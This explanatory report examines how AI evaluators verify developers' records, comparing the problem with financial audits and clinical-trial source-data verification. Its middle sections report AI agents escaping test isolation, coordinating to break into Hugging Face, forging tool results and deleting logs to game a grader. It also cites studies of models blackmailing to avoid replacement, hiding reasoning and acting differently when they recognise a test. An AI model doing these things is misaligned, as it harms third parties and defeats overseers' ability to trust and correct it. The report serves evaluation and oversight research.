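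METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of the evidence rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores. For Anthropic's models alone, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

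METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

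METR has good grounds for believing that the evidence exists and that its contents are roughly what METR takes them to be. To deceive the team, Anthropic would have had to keep false figures for benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use consistent with one another and with the memories of fifteen employees for eleven weeks. That would be far harder than giving a false answer on a form. The team could much more easily have overlooked a few missing or mistaken entries in an internal database. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so trusting the records did not make the team confident about what they meant.

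The public has to trust Anthropic's records, METR's reading of them and METR's judgement that the redactions were not misleading. The public record offers only a partial check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that one could argue from released models alone that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make the acceleration hard to deny, but outsiders cannot test them.

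Still, an evaluator who has read both versions of a document can give readers information they would otherwise lack. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same risk report. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close Anthropic was to a threshold it had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in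 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Redaction had been a smaller issue in earlier reviews. For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR the text with and without the proposed cuts and asked it to comment publicly on their general scope, the stated reasons for them, how they were balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any were material to METR's disagreements. METR found the cuts small and the reasons fair, and confirmed that the public version marked every cut. It also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about the removed information on differences between models. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in another report.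 Four were labelled as intellectual property, and METR found that one of these contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. An outsider could not make these modest checks without the full text.

Deeper access makes the problem worse because the most informative records of how a company trains its models are also the ones its competitors most want. Some redactions in the November assessment were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. Letting more people read the full material in confidence might help. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce does this through the board committee, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain METR's full report.

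### Penalties, whistleblowers and the auditor's rule

Financial auditors also rely on statements from the company they examine. At the end of an audit, management signs a letter confirming, among other things, that it has given the auditor all the relevant information. ISA 580, the international auditing standard on such letters, treats them as necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. Auditors give more weight to evidence they obtain directly, and still more to evidence from someone outside the company. For example, they write to a firm's bank to confirm how much cash it has, as well as asking management.

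METR's checklist closely resembles the letter in which a company's management vouches for its accounts to a financial auditor. An embedded evaluator who queries a training database gets better evidence, because they obtain it directly, but the database still belongs to the developer. Evaluators usually have no equivalent of the bank that confirms a company's balances to an auditor, because nobody outside the developer keeps an independent copy of its training and test records.

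The law also backs the management letter, since executives who lie to their auditors can face prosecution. The law that backs a developer's answers is newer and weaker. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The ban also applies to unpublished statements, so it probably covers many checklist answers. It exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would probably have protected Anthropic's first answer about the chain of thought had the law been in force.

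Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It cannot exceed $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A large developer might lose more from delaying a release by a week. The prospect of handing over internal documents in a lawsuit probably deters developers more than the penalty does. SB 53 also requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents they must publish, as far as they can without revealing what they withheld. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

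The European Union's fines for misleading information are much larger, but they apply to what a company tells the European Commission, and a false answer to METR would not by itself incur one. The fines come from the AI Act, since the code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and carries none of its own. The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission asks for it. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose these fines. A company that told METR one thing and the Commission another would still create evidence against itself.

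A developer can be penalised for a false statement about training only if someone finds out, and that person is most likely an employee. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the matter, but not reports to a private evaluator. An employee who volunteers in an interview with METR that an official answer is false therefore relies mainly on the company's permission to talk. In the EU, the AI Act extends general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, and the code of practice lists freedom from retaliation as a sign of a healthy safety culture.

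During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents it depended on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risk. This answer is useful to have on record because a later disclosure could show it to be false. But it is the company's own account, and it covers only complaints employees made through the company's channels.

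### The evaluators' own ties

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent, has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rules applied to it.

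The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank supervisor can stay when the bank wants it to leave, while METR needs the developer's permission. The point about staff also has some force, since the equivalent of two and a half people had eleven weeks to study the research of an entire frontier company. METR is better placed on money because it doesn't depend on a developer's fees. It takes no payment for its assessments, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

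METR's published judgements are some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. In May 2026 it wrote that Anthropic's case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning line. Those disagreements were about how to interpret what Anthropic had shown it, so they are weaker evidence about whether METR would press a company it suspected of withholding records, which might end its access.

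METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with AI companies affected its decisions on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

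It also let any participant leave without public notice before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and withdrawn, the published report would look the same.

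## When the model alters the record

An evaluator may receive false records even if the developer answers every question truthfully and hands over every file it has, because a capable model may be able to falsify some of those records.

A record is within the model's reach if the model can alter either the stored file or what goes into it. In the programming example, a log that the virtual computer saves in one of its own folders is within reach, since the model has a command line there. The harness's transcript is stored on another machine, but the model may still be able to alter what goes into it. When the model asks for a list of files, the harness relies on software inside the virtual computer to run the command and return the output. If the model takes over that software, the harness will store a false answer. The chain of thought is always at least partly within reach, because the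 model writes it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, escaped the controls that isolated them and found one another on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

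OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had already spoiled METR's time horizon estimate.

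After reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents expected a grading model to check each transcript for how the agent had obtained its flag, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Many agents could already work out their flags by an illegitimate route and expected to fail if the transcript showed it, which gave them a reason to falsify it. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

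If an evaluator announces that cheating found in a transcript will count as failure, a score-seeking model has a motive to forge the transcript. Evaluators should therefore expect more forgery attempts once scores depend on the transcripts' contents.

### False entries in genuine transcripts

METR found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word REAL and then pause. The recorded output is instead SPOOFTEST, with no pause, because the computer never ran the command shown.

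The forgeries became more serious within two days. On 9 July agents could only add false text in front of a command's real output, so a careful reader could still see the true result. Early on 11 July they learned to suppress the real output. Later that morning they could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, so both the command and the result in the record could be false.

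These entries were already false when OpenAI's system stored them, so faithful recording failed, but integrity held because the system kept exactly what it received. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the false entries too.

Agents that had seen a flag illegitimately also tried to remove the evidence by changing existing entries, which would have broken the record's integrity. Some edited or deleted log files inside their containers, the isolated environments they worked in, but OpenAI produced the transcripts by a different mechanism. Others tried to force a container reset, which would have wiped recent activity from the transcript.

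| Record | Could the agents reach it? | What METR found | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log files inside the agent's container | Yes | Agents edited and deleted them, with no effect on the transcripts | Integrity |
| Tool results on their way into the transcript | Yes | False results in at least 96 transcripts | Faithful recording |
| Entries already in the transcript | Not as far as METR could tell | Many attempts to change them, no known success by 13 July | Integrity |
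| Activity shortly before a container reset | Yes, if they could trigger a reset | Resets erased an estimated 3–4% of activity, with no sign that agents had forced them on purpose | Completeness |
| Messages on the board | Yes | Some attempts to edit or delete them, no known success | Integrity |

The resets erased the agents' memory along with the transcript. One agent mentioned in its reasoning that it had found messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

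### How far the investigators could check

The figure of 96 is a minimum. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts. An early search for deception missed the false tool results completely, and a later search for tampering found the 96 but missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. All the forgeries METR found were small tests, often with obvious markers such as SPOOFTEST, and the agents celebrated in their reasoning when a forgery worked.

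METR looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but could not rule them out. It doubts that there were any, because there is a large gap between a labelled test and a forgery that erases its own traces, and METR would have expected to see attempts in between. The agents also had to prepare each forgery with steps that appear in the transcript, so a reader who spots those steps knows which later results to distrust. This reasoning is good for the period METR examined, which ended on 13 July. By 19 July, agents had broken much further into OpenAI's infrastructure, and METR had no transcripts from those days. OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board.

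METR had to rely on OpenAI's statements for other points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. METR could request data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. It also could not query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

METR could test completeness more directly because it had two records of the same events, the board and the transcripts. It drew messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack to a transcript in that set. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then ran a simple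 search for use of the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

With the combined set, METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a likely author for six more. With one message in the sample unattributed, METR can be 95% confident that missing agents wrote less than about 5% of all messages. The check can't detect missing agents that never posted, but it is stronger evidence than an assurance that nothing is missing, and it uncovered a serious, unintended gap. METR had already submitted two drafts based on the smaller set, both with warnings about its completeness.

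### The victim's own records

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It had records that OpenAI did not control and, as the victim, a stronger reason to follow up signs of an intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion in its own security data and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model. OpenAI began the investigation that led to Hugging Face only after an alert on 19 July. Its responders had connected odd network activity to ExploitGym and the message board as early as 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

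OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account in its own investigation. Each company had collected its evidence without knowing what the other held, so the match was hard to explain by chance or by an error in one company's logs.

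A second record can also expose a forged transcript that shows no sign of tampering. Suppose an agent sends a request to Hugging Face while its transcript shows a harmless command. Hugging Face still logs the request. To hide it, the agent must alter both the developer's logs and Hugging Face's so that they agree.

The agents could also reach some of the victim's evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's forensic summary, which covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs on a third-party machine the agents controlled, and compared them with its own platform logs. OpenAI reports that agents also gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. Any log kept only on that machine would have been no safer than one in an agent's container.

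Hugging Face's records were also a poor guide to motive. The company inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, had an AI tool classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The tool classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check those classifications closely.

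Most evaluations have no victim whose records could be checked against the evaluation's own. If a model cheats on a programming task without leaving its environment, only the developer or the evaluator will have any trace of it. An evaluator can partly make up for this by recording network traffic on a separate machine and by running the finished program somewhere the model has never had access to.

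### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

METR based its findings about motive on the agents' chain of thought, and there were reasons to take it seriously in this case. The agents wrote openly about breaking rules and forging results. They appeared to assume that a grader would not look at their reasoning, and METR found no case of an agent planning to manipulate its own chain of thought. But METR could search only for motives that the agents had written down.

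*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. They also trained a model in six environments where an illegitimate shortcut earned the reward. The model learned to use the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

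Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The models could also easily use the hints without writing out any reasoning. A model that has to coordinate an attack over several days probably needs to write down much of its plan, which makes it harder to keep its purpose out of the text. The results are more worrying for short decisions, such as whether to take a shortcut or underperform on purpose.

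A transcript with unfaithful reasoning still accurately records what the model wrote. It fails as a faithful record only when a reader takes it to show why the model acted. For example, tool records alone can support the claim that the model opened the answer file, but the claim that it did so by accident depends on the chain of thought.

Software can find some mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a tool in which one language model reads another's reasoning and final answer and labels the pair consistent or inconsistent. The tool should catch a model that argues for B and then answers A, but it would miss one that takes a hint and then builds a sensible argument for the hinted answer. Its instructions therefore bar the judging model from making claims about what happened inside the other model.

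### Tests that the model recognises

Even if every record is accurate, a model may behave differently because it has worked out that it is in a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

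This comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the restraint, since the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. If it did, however, the measured rate would depend on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r* when it thinks a situation is real and at rate *t* when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises a fraction *a* of its tests, the evaluator will observe

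*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

With the two rates above, a model that recognises half its tests would appear to misbehave in 31% of runs. If a successor recognised 90% of them and otherwise behaved identically, the figure would fall to 11%. An evaluator comparing the two would report a large improvement in safety that users would never see. No check on the logs would reveal the problem, which is that the model's behaviour in tests does not represent its behaviour in use.

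Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. When shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Apollo Research later found signs of suspicion in 52% of GPT-5.5 samples. This is a different measurement, so it does not form a trend with the 83% figure. The 52% may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

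Evaluators can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, showed models a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The ExploitGym agents knew that something would score them, and much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to find out how. The same models may therefore misbehave less in ordinary use, where they have no score to raise.

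### AI tools that read transcripts

People cannot read transcripts as fast as tests produce them. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs, in which nine models each tried 71 hacking tasks ten times. Many of the transcripts exceed 10,000 words. If every transcript were 10,000 words long, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

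Evaluators use scanners, which are programs that search logs for a pattern. Some look for fixed words, and others use a language model to judge each transcript. CAISI's tool gives three models the transcript, the context of the task and examples of the behaviour to look for, and combines their scores. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding its solution online, and one case in which o3 had done so. It found none among nine other models.

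Scanners can also show that a test measured the wrong thing. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK institute, CAISI and METR, describe a Cybench run with unexpectedly low scores. They read some of the failures and saw that the model had sometimes declined to continue, often calling a step too dangerous, so the scores had probably measured its willingness as well as its ability. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few refusals, because models refuse in many different words, and the team concluded that it needed a language model to count them.

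To measure a scanner's errors, people label a sample of transcripts by hand and compare their labels with the scanner's. If the scanner flags a share *s* of the transcripts that contain the behaviour and a share *f* of those that do not, and it flags a share *a* overall, then the true share is

(*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The 96 transcripts METR flagged are about 7.4% of its set. If none were false alarms and the search caught 80% of the transcripts with false tool results (*s* = 0.8), the true share would be about 9%. METR knew that its search missed cases but had no measured value for *s*.

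Misses are hardest to measure for rare behaviours. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a forgery, and that a scanner flags nine of them along with 5% of the rest. Reviewers can manage to read the 59 or so flagged transcripts, about 50 of which are false alarms. To look for misses, they might read 100 of the other 941 and find no forgeries. They could then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged transcripts contain one. This allows for up to 28 misses, about three times as many forgeries as the scanner found.

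The reading model can also make mistakes. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and its AI tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One tool overlooked a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately given malicious code an innocent description. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

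Preparing the data can introduce further gaps. Dubois and colleagues suggest removing incomplete runs before analysis, which makes sense for producing a fair capability score. In the Hugging Face incident, the most important coordinating agents all stopped abruptly early on 12 July, and an unknown share of the transcripts end prematurely. An evaluator who kept only completed runs might have discarded the most important evidence.

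A forgery in the record would mislead even a scanner that always agrees with expert readers, because the experts label the same transcripts that the scanner reads. If an agent has replaced a tool result with a plausible false one, the experts and the scanner will both mark the run as clean, and the scanner's measured error rate will stay at zero. Using three reviewing models instead of one would not help, because all three read the same false result. *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing long agent runs, notes that what reviewers can inspect depends on the source records.

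Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, after commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests. This avoided using the attackers' model to read the evidence, though Hugging Face did not yet know which model that was. Other evaluators could make the same choice deliberately. But if an agent had left a convincing false entry in its logs, GLM-5.2 could not have detected it from those logs alone. Hugging Face could have caught it by comparing the logs with its platform records.

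## Checking records against their source: what clinical trials learned

Hugging Face compared its logs with a second set of records because intruders had broken in, but in drug trials such comparisons are routine. A drug company usually pays for the trial that regulators use to decide whether it may sell its product. As the trial's sponsor, it also writes the plan, recruits the hospitals and analyses the results, so regulators have long had to judge evidence from a party with a stake in the outcome. One of their main checks is source data verification, which means comparing the reported data with the original hospital records.

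### How a monitor checks a hospital

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure and writes 140 in the hospital notes. The notes are the source. A colleague copies the figure into a case report form, the standard form, now usually electronic, on which the sponsor collects each patient's data. Some weeks later a monitor, who works for the sponsor or a contractor, visits the hospital:

1. The monitor confirms that the patient exists and signed a consent form.
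2. The monitor compares the form with the notes, field by field.
3. If the form says 104 and the notes say 140, the monitor sends the hospital a query.
4. Hospital staff correct the form or explain the difference, and the database keeps the old value as well as the new one.
5. The monitor also reads the notes for events that are missing from the form, such as an emergency admission that nobody reported.

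The protocol of *Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)*, a recent trial, requires hospitals to keep a source document for everything on the form. These documents include laboratory notes, patients' diaries, pharmacy dispensing records and data from automated instruments. Different people and machines produce them, often for reasons unrelated to the trial, so a forger would have to make several of them agree.

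In a clinical trial, the hospital keeps the source records. Under ICH E6, the guideline on trial conduct that drug regulators and the industry agreed on through the International Council for Harmonisation, the sponsor must not have exclusive control of the data that hospitals report. The current version says this is to prevent undetectable changes.

A match between the form and the notes shows only that somebody copied correctly. The two will still agree if the nurse misread the dial or a doctor invented the notes. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on the method in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* and criticised sponsors for concluding from "all data were verified against the source" that the data were correct.

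### The Poisson case

The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a research group based in Pittsburgh, ran some of the trials that changed breast cancer surgery. One helped establish that, for many women, removing the tumour and giving radiotherapy works as well as removing the breast. St. Luc Hospital in Montreal, where the surgeon Roger Poisson led the work, entered 1,504 patients in NSABP trials between 1977 and February 1991.

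In June 1990 staff at the Pittsburgh office found two copies of one patient's operation report that were identical except for the date of surgery, which was 19 June 1987 in one and 29 June in the other. Only the later date made her eligible for the trial. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (1993), NSABP then compared a larger sample of St. Luc's reports with the originals in the hospital's charts and found five more discrepancies, in dates or in the results of a hormone test.

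The staff were slow to suspect fraud. The Cancer Letter recounts that one manager first wondered whether a French-speaking hospital simply kept its records differently. An audit in September found more discrepancies, but in December he still wrote that he saw no evidence of intentional falsification. In January 1991 he and two other auditors reviewed 120 cases in Montreal. On the third day he found two versions of a laboratory report, one labeled "vrai" (true) and the other "faux" (false). Poisson admitted the falsifications in a letter the next month.

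Federal investigators reviewed the charts of all 1,504 patients and found 115 fabrications or falsifications affecting 99 patients. All but one of the 115 concerned eligibility. Poisson's data staff had made the changes on his instructions. NIH's *Final Findings of Scientific Misconduct* (1993) dates the changes from 1977 to 1990 and records that the government barred him from federal research money for eight years. Time's *Breast Cancer* adds that his office submitted progress reports on one woman two years after her death.

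The falsifications did not change the trials' main conclusions. The US Department of Justice said in 1995 that Poisson had put fraudulent data into 14 of 22 studies. It also said that a reanalysis without his falsified data, and later studies by other groups, had confirmed the finding on breast-conserving surgery. About 16% of the patients in that trial were his, the Roanoke Times reported, so most of the evidence came from elsewhere. The falsifications did more damage to trust. The public heard little about the case until a newspaper ran it on the front page in March 1994. The National Cancer Institute, which funded NSABP, then forced out the group's chairman and, as The Cancer Letter reported from a congressional hearing, made major changes to its monitoring and auditing.

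NSABP had been auditing its hospitals throughout those 13 years, but it examined only eight charts at each one, whatever the hospital's size. If somebody has altered a fraction *f* of the records, and a checker who always recognises an alteration examines *n* records at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 99 of 1,504 patients affected, *f* is about 6.6%, so an audit of eight charts had a 42% chance of including at least one of them. The auditors would have needed 44 charts for a 95% chance. In the early years, when Poisson altered only a handful of cases, the chance was lower. The number of charts matters far more than the share of the hospital's patients they represent, so eight would have been too few even at a small hospital.

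Poisson had kept the true versions, so the auditors could find them. If he had altered the hospital's charts and thrown the originals away, a monitor comparing the reports with the charts would have found no discrepancies.

### What checking everything finds

By the late 1990s, many sponsors were sending monitors to check every data point at every hospital. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) attribute this practice to high-profile frauds and to the 1996 version of ICH E6, which advised that trials generally need on-site monitoring but did not require monitors to check every data point.

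The practice is expensive. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, put on-site monitoring for this purpose at up to a quarter of a trial's total cost. They also analyzed operational data from 1,168 completed studies. In the median study, source data verification led hospitals to correct 1.1% of the data. All methods together, including automatic checks that reject impossible values, led to corrections of 3.7%. The researchers worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, and for Medidata, which sells software for trials, so they had an interest in finding it wasteful. Their figures also count only the errors that someone corrected, not those that monitors overlooked.

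Monitors seem to have been more useful for finding omissions. Hospitals entered 7.5% of all adverse events (harms to patients during the trial) within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week, which suggests the visit prompted some of those entries. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Sheetz and colleagues explain why omissions need a different kind of search. Software can remotely detect a missing scheduled blood test because it leaves a gap in the form, but an unreported illness leaves no gap because nobody expected an entry.

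A trial's results can stay almost the same despite many copying errors. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) analysed a British trial of 533 patients twice, with the original data and again after monitors had checked every important item against hospital records. The estimated effect on survival was the same to two decimal places, although the monitors had corrected 13 dates of death and added 29 deaths. The errors were about equally common in the two treatment groups, so they did not favour either treatment.

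Tumour response, a secondary outcome, changed more. The odds ratio in favour of the experimental treatment fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two datasets contained different scans. The monitors found 125 scans missing from the original data but missed 35 that were in it. They also failed to notice four ineligible patients the trial team already knew about.

Britain's Office for National Statistics was a better source for survival than the hospital, because it registers deaths for purposes unconnected with any trial and its staff had no reason to favour one treatment. Tudur Smith and colleagues obtained its dates and got the same result again, along with one death that neither dataset contained. They estimated that using the register cost about £2,000, compared with £21,000 for sending monitors to verify survival in hospital notes. However, the register could not at first confirm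 five of the deaths.

### Checking less, where it matters most

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration advised sponsors to focus on the data and procedures most critical to a trial, an approach called risk-based monitoring. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014) quotes the agency's judgment that this was more likely to protect patients than routine visits to every hospital and complete verification. The international guideline adopted the approach in its 2016 revision, ICH E6(R2), and retains it in the current version, E6(R3), from January 2025. Sponsors can now combine visits with remote checks and central statistical monitoring, which searches the pooled data for suspicious patterns.

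*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports ADAMON, a randomised study that tested whether lighter checking lets more problems through. The study assigned 213 hospitals in 11 academic trials to one of two regimes. Under the extensive regime, monitors verified all the data of every patient. Under the lighter one, they normally confirmed that each patient existed and had consented, but verified other key data for as few as a fifth of the patients, or half at hospitals with noticeable problems. Auditors who did not know which regime a hospital had followed then examined 1,618 patients' files for major violations of the rules.

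The auditors found at least one major violation in 64% of the files from extensively monitored hospitals and 59% of the files from the others. After adjusting for differences between trials and hospitals, the odds of a violation were 4% lower under lighter monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% lower to 39% higher. The team had decided in advance to accept odds up to about 82% higher. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

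The lighter regime may have done worse on omissions. The auditors listed 290 serious adverse events that hospitals had reported late or not at all. Hospitals had never reported 31% of the listed events under the lighter regime, compared with 18% under the other regime. The study was not designed to test this difference, but the difference fits what Sheetz and colleagues found about late entries.

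Sponsors that visit fewer hospitals have to choose which ones. In the TEMPER study, Stenning and colleagues examined three large cancer trials whose staff used warning signs, such as slow answers to queries, to decide where to send monitors. They paired 42 flagged hospitals with similar unflagged ones and sent monitors to both. The monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the flagged hospitals and 81% of the unflagged ones. When the team excluded problems with renewing patients' consent, as a review committee had recommended before the analysis, the figures were 86% and 60%. The warning signs helped somewhat to identify hospitals with problems, but a team that relied on them would have missed problems at most of the hospitals it did not visit. Trials units still rely on such methods. In *Monitoring in practice*, a 2020 survey by Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 36 of 37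 British academic units used some form of central monitoring to guide or supplement their visits.

There is little other evidence. A systematic review of studies comparing monitoring strategies found only eight that were eligible. Two of them compared risk-based with extensive monitoring, and the reviewers rated their evidence as moderately certain. Hamidi and colleagues found no absolute measure of how accurate source data verification is, so nobody knows exactly what sponsors lose by doing less of it.

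These studies mostly measured how well monitors find mistakes. More than 70% of TEMPER's findings concerned consent paperwork, and Tudur Smith and colleagues note that their trial offered no obvious incentive for fraud. The case for lighter checking therefore doesn't apply directly when a party intends to deceive. Full on-site checking can also miss fraud. In a European stroke trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues cite, one hospital fabricated the data of 438 patients. Monitors who visited the hospital didn't notice, but central checks of the pooled data exposed the fabrication.

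### What counts as a source record for an AI run

An AI evaluation has a similar chain of copies. An evaluator can check a published score against the transcripts, as a trial monitor checks the form against the notes. But the transcript is also a compilation, and several other records are closer to the events or independent of the harness.

| Record | What comparing it with the transcripts could reveal | Who normally holds it |
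|---|---|---|
| Raw token stream: the exact tokens the model generated | Edits to the model's output, or a summary in place of its reasoning | Developer |
| Job records: when each run started, on which machine and with which checkpoint | Missing runs, or the wrong checkpoint | Developer for its own tests; an evaluator testing through the API has its harness's job records, but not the server's |
| Network records: which connections the test environment made | Actions that the transcript leaves out | Whoever runs the test environment |
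| Logs of an outside tool provider, such as a search engine or code-hosting site | Requests that the transcript leaves out or misdescribes | The provider |
| Usage and billing records for rented computers | Much more computation than the reported runs needed | The cloud company, if the developer rents its machines |

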